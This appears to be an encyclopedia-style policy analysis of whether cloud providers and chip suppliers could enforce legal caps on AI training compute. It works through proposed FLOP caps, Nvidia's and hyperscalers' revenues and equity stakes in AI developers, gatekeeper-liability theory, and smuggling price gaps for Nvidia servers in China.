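# Private enforcement of AI compute quotas by cloud and chip suppliers

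## Compute quotas and the firms that could enforce them

A compute quota is a legal limit on how much computing power an AI developer may buy, hold or use. Researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems have proposed several kinds of quota. Many of these proposals leave part of the enforcement to suppliers, meaning the firms that design or sell AI chips, build them into servers, or rent out their computing power. This is generally called delegated enforcement, where the state requires a private firm to detect, refuse or report violations by others. But suppliers earn their revenue by selling more computing power, and a quota would require them to sell less. Whether a quota can rely on suppliers depends partly on what they can see and refuse, and on how much revenue they would lose by refusing.

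### What a quota would count

During training, an AI model learns from a large body of data, which requires the hardware to perform an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Writers abbreviate the two quantities in nearly the same way, so people often confuse them.

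The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. No large training run keeps its chips at their peak, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% of peak, 29,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 10²⁶ FLOP:

29,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million ≈ 10²⁶

The result depends on the assumptions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) equates the same total with around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak, but if each chip's peak is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that fleet would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A gap of this size matters for enforcement because a supplier's invoices list chips and hours, which can be converted into FLOP only by assuming a rate of use. US export controls avoid the problem by rating the hardware alone. They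 use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's capacity that officials can add up over a shipment.

A quota can apply to a training run, a developer's stock of chips, or the whole market, and different suppliers could observe each.

A cap on a training run limits the total FLOP that may go into one model. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power in their data centres, come closest to observing this total. They know how many chips each customer had and for how long, so they can calculate the most compute the customer could have used in a run. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that this can be well above the actual figure, because developers repeat and refine their work and may rent two to four times the compute that the training itself uses. If a developer splits a run between two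 providers, each sees only part of it. The firm that sold the chips cannot observe the run.

A cap on holdings limits the number of chips that one party may own or rent at a time. Chip designers and server makers know their own sales, and cloud providers know their own rentals, but no single firm knows a party's total holdings, and chips change hands after the first sale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. A cap on holdings would therefore need a register that pools many suppliers' records, and most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one.

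A cap on total sales limits how many chips the industry may make or sell in a given period. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) lists limits on chip production alongside limits on access and use. A sales cap is the easiest quota to monitor, because a few firms at the top of the supply chain can count their output without knowing anything about the final customer. It does not determine who gets the chips.

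### From chip designer to developer

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but normally own no factories, so contract manufacturers, called foundries, make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips need. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If any of these firms refused to supply its product, it would hold up production for every customer further down the supply chain. Refusal is therefore suited to enforcing a cap on total sales but of little use against one developer that has exceeded its allowance, especially since the foundry may never learn who that developer is.

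The designer decides who receives the finished chips, so it is the first supplier that can turn away a particular buyer. But the buyer is often a server maker, which mounts the chips in machines and sells them to data-centre owners, sometimes through distributors. Each of these firms can refuse an order, but may know only its immediate customer. Their leverage also ends with the sale. Egan and Heim observe that once a chip has gone abroad, the seller can neither recall it nor control its use.

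A cloud provider is in a better position to enforce a quota because it sells a continuing service. It can refuse a customer at the start or cut the customer off months later. Legal scholars call such a company a gatekeeper, meaning a private party that can prevent a violation by withholding something the violator needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant cloud providers outside China. Smaller cloud firms that specialise in AI chips, known as neoclouds, compete with them.

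Some of the largest AI developers rent little or no computing power. Sastry and colleagues name Meta, Google and Amazon as companies big enough to own theirs. These developers have no cloud provider to enforce a quota, so the last outside firm that could refuse to supply them is the one that sells their chips. Google even designs its own AI chips, which it rents out and uses to train models.

Heim and colleagues try to close this gap by treating in-house computing as a form of provision, so that a company could not escape its duties by labelling its use internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself, without the independent check that makes a cloud provider attractive as an enforcer. Egan and Heim also thought the US government would probably need new legal authority to regulate in-house computing.

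### Proposed caps and existing thresholds

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would make training illegal above a specific amount of compute. The lowest cap is in Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft of an international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence. The others are in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button", Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table gives the figures as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. The H100 column uses the conversion above to show how many chips would reach each cap in 100 days at 40% of peak.

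| Proposal | Strict cap on training (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it | Licensing or monitoring starts at (FLOP) | Strict cap on computing speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 290 | 10²² | not set |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | not set | not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

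One of Koopmanschap and Barten's entries is doubtful. They list the figure of 10²⁵ as a strict cap, but Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap, introduce it as an example of a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, with closer scrutiny for anyone who crosses it.

The strict caps differ by a factor of a thousand, which changes the supplier's task. Very few customers can assemble 290,000 H100s, and a cloud provider's sales staff would know each of them, but far more customers can rent 290. Low caps also give the state fewer ways to check compliance itself. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Inspectors looking for clusters well below 10,000 chips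 would have to rely heavily on sales and rental records, and therefore on the firms that keep them.

No government appears to have a general cap on training compute in force as of December 2026. The compute thresholds in current law trigger duties instead. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 attaches transparency duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer may exceed either threshold if it carries out the duties. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 similarly required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. US export controls are closer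 to a quota because they restrict what suppliers may sell to certain countries, but they do not limit domestic developers.

Recent US federal proposals also impose duties. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes draft legislation from October 2026 that combines safety frameworks, independent assessments and incident reports. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Business Today lists no provisions that limit compute.

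On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety cutoff at 10²⁵ FLOP as a burden on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is about right, the two highest caps in the table would keep the leading developers at their current scale, and the two lower ones would forbid training runs of a size they already carry out. Any of these quotas would therefore reduce the orders that suppliers could otherwise expect to fill.

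### The case for delegation

The original argument for using cloud providers as a checkpoint arose from a gap in export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim proposed adapting the know-your-customer (KYC) checks used in banking. Above a set amount of compute, a provider would have to establish who the customer was, who owned it and what it intended to do. The provider would also keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They suggested starting with a threshold of about the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models.

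Egan and Heim chose cloud providers because only a small number of firms can supply computing power on this scale, and most of them are large enough to absorb the cost of compliance. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they already have the figures needed to calculate a customer's total FLOP without looking at its code or data. They would also know about a very large customer in advance, since chips are scarce and an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally involves negotiation with a sales team. Where the eventual total is uncertain, Egan and Heim proposed that the provider set warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end access at the threshold if the customer had not passed the checks. They saw the provider's power to suspend service at any time as the main advantage over controls on chips. They also preferred this scheme to a blanket ban on Chinese cloud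 customers, which they expected to reduce American firms' market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

They also saw ways the scheme could fail. A customer might split its work among several accounts or providers, and antitrust law might restrict providers from sharing the information that would expose this. The regulator would know less about the technology than the firms it regulated, and might not notice a provider that neglected its checks. They proposed spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers and substantial penalties.

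A year later Heim and colleagues widened the proposal from customer checks to four roles for what they call compute providers:

- As a **securer**, the provider protects models and data from theft.
- As a **record keeper**, it stores information on who used how much computing power, and gives it to the authorities when the law demands.
- As a **verifier**, it checks customers' identities and whether their use of the chips fits what they declared.
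- As an **enforcer**, it withholds, reduces or ends service to a customer that breaks the rules.

A quota would rely mainly on record keeping, verification and enforcement, since security has little to do with quantity. Heim and colleagues judge record keeping and the power to shut off an account to be highly feasible with the tools that providers already use. Verification is harder, and a separate technical literature examines how much a provider can learn about a workload from outside. They keep verification and enforcement separate because a provider might cut off a customer on information from a law-enforcement agency, or might find a violation and leave the response to the regulator. They also suggest something close to a quota, in which providers could prevent or pause a run once its total compute exceeded what the developer's approval allowed. The US government had no authority to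 require this when they wrote.

However, a quota places different demands on the provider than a customer check does. Egan and Heim could expect KYC to be a light burden because so few customers would cross the threshold, and they could expect some goodwill because Microsoft had itself called for KYC. Checking a customer's ownership takes some staff time and occasionally loses the provider a sale. A quota applies to the same few customers, who place the largest orders, and the provider has to turn away some of that business to enforce it.

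Heim and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say providers need oversight of their own because they set prices and choose their customers. Where provider and developer are one firm or close partners, the two have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Heim and colleagues want outside scrutiny in such cases, and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves. But even a provider with no stake in its customer earns money on every chip-hour it sells above the limit, and the customer wants those hours too. The provider would need some other reason to refuse or report an order that benefits them both.

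## What suppliers earn from AI compute and what they own in AI developers

Nvidia's accounts are the clearest measure of what a supplier could lose under a quota, because almost all of its revenue now comes from AI chips and related equipment. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion (93%) came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products. If the data-centre business earned the same margin as the whole company, its gross profit for the quarter was about $80 billion.

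A supplier's margin indicates the cost of enforcement better than its revenue does. If Nvidia turned down a $100 million order and could not sell the chips to anyone else, it would lose about $75 million. A distributor that keeps 10% of the price would lose $10 million on the same order. The chip designer would therefore lose the most by refusing an order, though it is also the first supplier that can turn away a particular buyer.

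### Who buys the chips, and where

A few direct customers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. According to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), three of them made up 14%, 11% and 11% of sales in the October quarter. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, one direct customer made up 22%. But a direct customer is whoever buys from Nvidia itself, often a server maker or distributor. One server maker may build machines for several cloud providers, so these percentages do not show how much Nvidia depends on any one developer.

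Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre sales went to "hyperscale" customers, the operators of the largest data centres, and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. According to Fortune (2026), Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that demand from AI labs would contribute about a quarter of the company's business next year. At the October quarter's rate, that share would be about $29 billion every three months. Demand from labs overlaps with hyperscale sales because labs rent many of their chips from hyperscale companies.

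Nvidia's geographic revenue figures are a limited guide to where its products go. The company used to sort revenue by customers' billing location. According to the filing quoted by Wccftech, Singapore accounted for 22% of revenue on that basis in the quarter to July 2025, or about $10.3 billion. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing and that the products almost always go elsewhere.

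Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore no longer appears in the table. Its filing for the quarter to July 2026 restated the year-earlier figures on this basis (Nvidia, 2026). Customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $1.0 billion of the $46.7 billion in revenue for that earlier quarter. At least $9.3 billion of the sales billed to Singapore must therefore have gone to companies with headquarters in one of those three places.

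The new basis does not show where the chips run either. In the quarter to July 2026, customers based in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of Nvidia's revenue, and customers based in China, including Hong Kong, for $7.9 billion. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the direct customer's headquarters. Chips bought by a Taiwanese server maker may go to Texas, and those bought by a Chinese company may go to a data centre outside China. Nobody could use these tables to check a cap on chip holdings or to tell how many chips customers in Southeast Asia operate.

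### Large cloud providers

The biggest cloud providers sell storage, software and ordinary computing alongside AI chips, so their contracts with AI developers are a better guide than total revenue to what a quota would cost them. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note by the OECD's secretariat (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), lists an agreement, known from press reports, under which OpenAI would buy $300 billion of cloud services from Oracle over five years, or $60 billion a year if spread evenly. These are future orders (backlog), so Oracle receives the money only if it builds the capacity and OpenAI can pay.

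Microsoft has a similar, smaller commitment from Anthropic, which agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Fortune (2025).

With contracts of this size, a provider that enforces a quota risks losing the developer's whole account, not just the hours above the limit, to a competitor that checks less carefully. Developers also have alternatives. OpenAI, for example, has made agreements with Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and the chip designer Broadcom. A quota that applied to the customer across all providers would reduce this risk, because a competitor could not lawfully serve the excess either. But the careful provider would still be worse off if the competitor expected not to be caught.

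A large provider has some protection against losing a customer. It can use the vacated chips for its own products or rent them to someone else, and its other businesses continue to earn money. But it has already paid for the equipment. Hyperscale companies spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia products in a single quarter, and they have to recover that money from customers or from their own use of the chips.

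### Neoclouds and their lenders

A neocloud is much less able to absorb a loss. It typically borrows to buy its chips and pledges both the chips and its customer contracts as security, so the lender depends on a particular customer's rent for repayment.

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $800 million of the price for five years at 10% interest. It owes the lender about $211 million a year. One developer rents all the chips for $320 million a year, and running the data centre costs $80 million, which leaves $240 million to cover the payment. Now a quota forces the neocloud to withhold 10% of the developer's hours. Rent falls to $288 million. Most of the running costs stay the same, because the building and the staff cost as much as before, so about $208 million remains and the neocloud can no longer meet its payment in full. (These numbers are invented, but a thin margin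 over debt payments is what makes such a business fragile.)

If the neocloud defaults, the lender can take the chips, but they may have lost much of their value because new generations arrive quickly. Nvidia's latest platform, Vera Rubin, earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware. Lenders would therefore have good reason to object to any contract that let a neocloud cut off its main customer.

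The danger depends on how easily the neocloud can find another customer. When chips are scarce and other customers are below their own limits, it may rent out the withheld hours within days. If most large customers are at their limits at the same time, it may not find anyone to take those hours at the old price.

Nvidia has taken on part of this risk. Jackson and Hogg report that in September 2025 Nvidia placed an initial order of $6.3 billion with CoreWeave, a neocloud, and agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. By July 2026 Nvidia had $36 billion of commitments under agreements with what it calls AI clouds. These companies buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia promises to rent computing power from them. They can withdraw the capacity and sell it to other customers at a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. Under certain conditions, Nvidia also receives a share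 of what those customers pay.

Such a promise could make it cheaper for a neocloud to enforce a quota, since Nvidia would pay for the capacity a refused customer left behind, provided the agreement covers capacity the neocloud chose to empty. Nvidia would then bear the loss, paying for idle chips and possibly forgoing its share of the rent. The neocloud would therefore be enforcing the quota at the expense of the supplier it depends on most, which also decides how many new chips it gets.

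The total had fallen to $32 billion by October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, and Kress said Nvidia would remain selective. The same article quotes Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum, who considers neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" because they are unlikely to design competing chips. If he is right, Nvidia has a strategic reason to keep them growing, in addition to the income from each sale.

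### Stakes and purchase commitments

Several suppliers also own part of the developers they serve. Jackson and Hogg, citing the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describe these deals as minority stakes alongside a broader set of arrangements. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has been its partner since 2019. Amazon and Google each own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Nvidia also has ties to the cloud companies that operate between it and the developers. Fortune (2025) found in a November 2025 regulatory filing that Nvidia held a $3.3 billion stake in CoreWeave.

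The table sets out arrangements for which a filing, an announcement or a press report gives terms.

| Supplier and customer | Equity | Purchase or guarantee | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Microsoft to invest up to $5 billion | Anthropic to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity | Announced November 2025 (Fortune) |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Nvidia to invest up to $10 billion | Joint work on chips and models | Announced November 2025 (Fortune) |
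| Nvidia and OpenAI | Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed its systems | Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate | Investment announced September 2025 (Jackson and Hogg); guarantee signed August 2026 (Nvidia filing) |
| AMD and OpenAI | OpenAI may acquire 10% of AMD | OpenAI to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips | Announced October 2025 (Jackson and Hogg) |
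| Oracle and OpenAI | None listed | OpenAI to buy $300 billion of cloud services over five years | Press report, September 2025 (Jackson and Hogg) |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave | Nvidia held $3.3 billion of shares | Nvidia to buy unsold capacity; initial order $6.3 billion | Holding from filing of November 2025 (Fortune); order September 2025 (Jackson and Hogg) |

The 2025 announcements give upper limits and intentions, so they do not establish what each supplier owned at the end of 2026. Nvidia's investments in other companies stood at $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). That total includes holdings that have little to do with AI developers, such as its stake in the chipmaker Intel.

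Nvidia's holdings in other companies are thus worth about as much as its data-centre division's quarterly revenue. Anthropic has committed to spend six times as much on Azure as the maximum Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic. On these figures, requiring suppliers to sell their shares in developers would leave most of the financial conflict of interest in place.

In AMD's arrangement, by contrast, OpenAI may come to own part of its supplier. OpenAI would then benefit from AMD's sales as well as from its own use of the chips. AMD would risk offending a major shareholder if it refused an order.

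The lease guarantee may bind Nvidia to a developer for longer than any of the stakes. It covers a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, where an OpenAI affiliate is to lease space for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. If the affiliate defaults in certain ways, Nvidia must pay defined parts of the rent and the power bill. The guarantees take effect in phases from fiscal year 2029, and each lease runs for 20 years, although Nvidia's obligation ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will host almost exclusively Nvidia equipment. A quota that cut OpenAI's income could therefore reduce Nvidia's chip sales and, if the affiliate defaulted, leave Nvidia paying part of the rent and power bill.

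At about one kilowatt per chip, the ratio implied by Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite estimate, the site's 4.25 gigawatts would run roughly 4.25 million H100s. That is about 15 times the number needed to reach the highest proposed training cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, in 100 days. A training cap would still let OpenAI use much of the capacity to serve its customers, but a strict cap on holdings would make the campus hard to fill.

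### Three ownership positions

A supplier with no stake in its customer still loses revenue when it refuses an order. This is the simplest conflict of interest, but it is a large one for Oracle, which appears to own no stake in OpenAI and has $300 billion of orders from it.

A supplier that owns part of its customer also loses money on its shares if the quota slows the developer's growth, which gives it another reason to help hide a violation. But it may also know more about the developer's plans. Jackson and Hogg point out that even a stake too small to give control can bring governance rights, which open channels of communication. They worry that competitors might use these channels to coordinate. A regulator could try to use the same access by requiring the shareholder to report what it learns.

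Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so each would have to enforce a quota against its own research and would gain from being lenient. A firm that also rents computing power to competing developers, as Google does, would gain from enforcing their quotas strictly, because that would hold them back.

Competition authorities have worried about a version of this problem. Jackson and Hogg explain that an integrated firm can profit from denying competitors a key input, even if it loses money in the short term, and that partnerships may create the same temptation. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that partnerships could reinforce or extend market power through the supply chain. These concerns are about possible harm, and Jackson and Hogg describe enforcement in OECD countries as limited so far, with some investigations under way. They also credit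 partnerships with giving developers access to computing power without huge capital spending. A quota would add to the concern by giving an integrated supplier a lawful reason to turn a rival away.

Many companies hold more than one of these positions. Google rents chips to customers in which it has no stake, owns part of Anthropic and trains its own Gemini models. By July 2026 Nvidia, usually thought of as a pure supplier, had committed $29 billion to renting cloud capacity for its own research, which includes the Nemotron family of AI models. A rule on conflicts of interest would therefore have to address each supplier's relationship with each customer. Labelling a whole company "independent" or "integrated" would miss most of the important cases.

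### Revenue that a quota would forbid

The $80 billion of quarterly gross profit calculated above comes from all of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but most quotas would forbid only some of those sales. Suppose AI labs account for a quarter of Nvidia's revenue and a quota cuts their purchases by a fifth. Nvidia would lose 5% of its revenue, or $5.8 billion a quarter at the October rate, and about $4.3 billion of gross profit. It would lose nothing if it could sell all of those chips to other customers at the same price.

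The second outcome is plausible under a cap on training runs or on one party's holdings. Nvidia reported supply constraints in its July filing, and Kress has described its products as "fungible", meaning that other customers could use them if a partner changed its plans. A cap on the industry's total sales would cost Nvidia far more, because there would be no permitted buyer for the excess. Nvidia would also still owe its suppliers. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October, with $203 billion due in fiscal year 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders, but cancelling may cost money. Nvidia would therefore have most reason to resist a cap on total sales, which is also the easiest quota to monitor.

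A regulator could not tell from published accounts where a given quota would fall between these extremes. Nvidia breaks down its data-centre revenue by type of customer, but not by whether the chips train models or run finished ones. It also does not report what each developer would have bought without a limit, or who else would have bought the chips and at what price. To estimate the profit at stake, the regulator would need the suppliers' order books and waiting lists, and the suppliers would know that this information could affect how strictly it supervised them.

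## Economic theory: when liability makes a supplier enforce

Economists have studied a similar problem among police and regulators, who can sometimes earn more by ignoring a violation than by acting on it. Becker and Stigler proposed two remedies in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974).

One way to deter bribery is to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they lose money if they are dismissed. Suppose an official can take a $100,000 bribe, and the employer has a 20% chance of finding out, in which case the official loses both the bribe and the job. An honest official keeps the extra pay for certain, while a corrupt one has an 80% chance of keeping both the extra pay and the bribe. Honesty therefore pays only if the extra pay is at least $400,000, since an 80% chance of keeping $500,000 is worth $400,000 on average. Becker and Stigler show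 that the employer can recover the cost of the extra pay by charging an entrance fee for the job, which works like a bond that the official earns back through honest work.

Their other remedy is to let private enforcers keep the fines. As Landes and Posner describe the plan in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974; journal article 1975), private firms would investigate and prosecute violations, keep the whole fine if they won, and pay the defendant's legal costs if they lost. Landes and Posner found that this would produce too much enforcement. Suppose an offence does $1 million of harm. The state could catch every offender and fine each one $1 million, but catching one in ten and fining each $10 million is cheaper and gives the same expected fine. A public agency can keep to that rate, but private firms would earn $10 million per conviction, so they would spend up to that amount on each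 one and catch a larger share of offenders than the state intended.

Later work points to the opposite danger. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* argues that if a single enforcer earns money for each detection, it may monitor too little, because strong deterrence would leave it fewer offenders to catch.

A supplier would not normally receive the fines its customers pay for exceeding a compute quota, so it has reason to enforce too little unless the state rewards it for refusing sales above the quota or punishes it for making them. But a supplier rewarded with a share of the fines could let a customer exceed the quota and then report it. Proposals such as Egan and Heim's rely mainly on penalties.

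### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they might be able to prevent, even though they are not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. He set four conditions, and suppliers of computing power meet some of them better than others.

**Penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter enough.** This is most plausible for a foreign developer that domestic courts cannot reach, or for a shell company with no assets, and less obvious for a large domestic developer, which has property to seize and executives to prosecute. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, would also require that gatekeeper liability, combined with liability for the company and individuals responsible, deter at lower cost than the alternatives. He thinks few such regimes can be shown to do so. The best argument for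 supplier liability under a quota is that a supplier can withhold the chips or stop the run, whereas a court can fine the developer only after the violation, and advocates of quotas fear harm that no fine could repair.

**Gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to prevent the misconduct.** Suppliers meet this condition because they profit from orders above the quota. They profit so much, however, that they are unusual examples of Kraakman's gatekeepers. An accountant who overlooks a client's fraud earns an ordinary fee, while a chip designer could earn hundreds of millions of dollars from one such order.

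**Gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.** A chip designer can refuse an order, but the buyer may find the same chips at a reseller or rent them. If a cloud provider stops a run halfway through, the customer may continue it with a competitor. Neither supplier can reliably prevent a violation alone, so the law would have to cover most of the market. Even then, a developer that already owns its chips would have no outside gatekeeper.

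**The law can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.** Cloud providers can use their billing records to measure how much compute each customer uses at little cost, but finding out whether two customers are secretly the same developer costs more. A chip seller would have to pay for inspections or build tracking into the product to learn much about its chips after the sale.

### The compliance condition

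Suppose a supplier receives an order that would take a customer over its quota. If it sells, it earns the profit on the forbidden sale but may have to pay a penalty. If it refuses, it earns the profit on its best lawful sale and bears the cost of the checks. It does better by complying when

p(F + L) ≥ G + c

where

- p is the chance that the state detects the violation and penalises the supplier;
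- F is the fine;
- L is the value of anything else the supplier would lose, such as a licence or its reputation;
- G is the profit on the forbidden sale less the profit on the best lawful sale;
- c is the cost of checking.

The condition treats the supplier as a single decision-maker that cares only about average profit. In practice, a salesperson may earn a commission this year on an order that leads to a fine five years later, by which time they have left. The company would then need its own controls to make its staff behave as the condition assumes.

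US export law gives a benchmark for F. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls, the Commerce Department may impose a civil fine for each violation of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has raised the lower figure to $374,474 for inflation, according to its *Penalties* page. For a large chip order, the maximum civil fine is therefore twice the order's value. A person who wilfully breaks the law can also be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years, and a convicted company can forfeit the gross proceeds of the sale. A domestic quota would need its own penalties, but legislators might well copy those in export law.

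For example, an order for 1,000 servers at $600,000 each would total $600 million. At a 70% margin, the supplier's profit would be $420 million. The maximum civil fine would be $1.2 billion. The table ignores c and L.

| What happens to the servers if the supplier refuses | G | Detection chance needed at the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| No other buyer, and the supplier has already built them | $600 million | 50% |
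| No other buyer, but the supplier avoids the production cost | $420 million | 35% |
| Other buyers take half, at 7% less | $231 million | 19% |
| Another buyer takes all of them, at 7% less | $42 million | 3.5% |

The required chance of detection is therefore ten times higher when the supplier has no other buyer and can avoid the production cost than when another buyer will take all the servers at a small discount. When the supplier can resell everything, the required chance is half the discount it has to accept.

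A chip designer that foresees a refusal can make fewer chips. Cloud providers are usually closer to the top row, because they have already bought their equipment and leaving it idle saves little except electricity.

These figures assume the largest fine the law allows. If the supplier expected to settle for a quarter of that, or $300 million, deterring the sale would require a 14% chance of detection when another buyer was available. Without another buyer, the required chance would be 140%, so the fine could not deter the sale even if the state detected every violation.

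### Refusing one buyer and limiting all of them

G is small whenever another buyer will take a refused order, and in a shortage many buyers are waiting. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026), ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered three million of one card that Nvidia may lawfully sell them, but suppliers could fill only about 10% of orders. If Nvidia refused one customer for that card, it would lose very little.

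The existing export controls benefit from this, because they forbid sales to some buyers while others, in the United States and elsewhere, are waiting for chips. A cap on one developer's holdings would work in the same way if the other developers stayed well below their own caps. But a quota that binds every large buyer at once removes the queue of waiting buyers. The supplier then moves from the last row of the table towards the first two, even though it makes the same chips and faces the same fine.

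A supplier's good record under export controls is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under a general quota. It may have complied because compliance cost it little.

Scarcity does not help every supplier equally, either. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that a cloud provider based in Singapore was struggling to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Even when chips are scarce worldwide, a particular data centre may have few lawful customers for its capacity because of its location and contracts. G therefore differs from supplier to supplier and could rise quickly if demand fell.

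### Resellers who can earn more than they can pay

A reseller faces a different calculation because it can buy at the ordinary price and sell at a smuggler's price. TechRadar reports that a "rack" of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 internationally and about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. This "rack" is almost certainly an eight-chip server. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), a Reuters report from April, gives a US price of about $550,000 for an eight-chip B300 server. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025), which relays the Financial Times, also uses "rack" for an eight-chip unit.

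By late November the price had risen again. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a Washington Post report of quotes between $3 million and $3.4 million in Shenzhen. These are asking prices, and the Chinese price in late 2025 is converted from four million yuan at The Standard's exchange rate. The last column shows the difference between the two prices before subtracting the costs of smuggling.

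| Date | Price in China | Price in the US or abroad | Difference per server | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $570,000 | about $500,000 | $70,000 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | about $1 million | about $550,000 | $450,000 | The Standard |
| October 2026 | about $2.8 million | about $600,000 | $2.2 million | TechRadar |
| November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | $2.4 million to $2.9 million | Ferreira |

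Industry sources told Reuters that the price rise in the spring followed a crackdown on smuggling. Enforcement therefore deters resellers by raising the chance of detection, but also encourages them by making each server that gets through more valuable. This second effect presumably has a limit. A Shenzhen trader quoted by The Insider (2026), a Russian outlet that summarised the Washington Post story, said that demand becomes very low above a certain price.

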